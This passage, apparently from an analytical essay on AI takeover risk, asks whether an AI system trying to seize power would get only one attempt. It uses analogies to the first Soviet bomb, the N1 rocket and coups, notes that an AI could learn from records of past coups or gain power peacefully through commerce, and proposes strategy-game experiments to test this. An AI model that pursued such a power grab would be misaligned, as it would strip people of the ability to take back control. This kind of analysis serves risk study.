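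The forecasting results don't show how much of the improvement came from general skill and how much from training or software designed for forecasting. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its makers could refine each part by checking the system's forecasts against what happened. One could separate the two causes by giving successive general models the same questions and sources, without the specialized training or software. Any improvement would then come from the models themselves.

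### Attempts that can't be repeated

Even a very skilled system might get only one chance at the final step. Carlsmith expects a serious failure to lead people to withdraw products, pass laws or make international agreements. A second attempt would then face different opponents and rules, so some of what the system had learned from the first would no longer apply, and the defenders would also have learned from the failure.

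First attempts sometimes succeed, as the first Soviet atomic bomb did, though its designers had a proven design to follow. An attempt to take power looks more like the N1 moon rocket, because an AI system could rehearse many of the parts but couldn't find out in advance how everyone would react to all of them together. A full rehearsal can't be essential, though, since some coup leaders have succeeded at their first attempt. They had spent their careers among the officers whose reactions they needed to predict. An AI system would lack that experience but might partly make up for it by learning from records of earlier coups.

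A system might also avoid a single decisive attempt. Carlsmith says its main route to power could be peaceful, such as providing goods and services that people value. It would then get regular feedback from its customers, and a failure might lose it only some sales. But sales would show how useful people found the system, not whether they could still take back control if they wanted to. The system might not find that out until somebody tried.

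Strategy games against unfamiliar opponents could show how much a lack of repetition matters. Researchers could compare a system's win rate in first games with its win rate after a hundred games against the same opponents. A rise from 55 to 60 per cent would suggest that repetition adds little to the system's general skill, while a rise from 20 to 60 per cent would suggest that a system with only one chance would be at a serious disadvantage.
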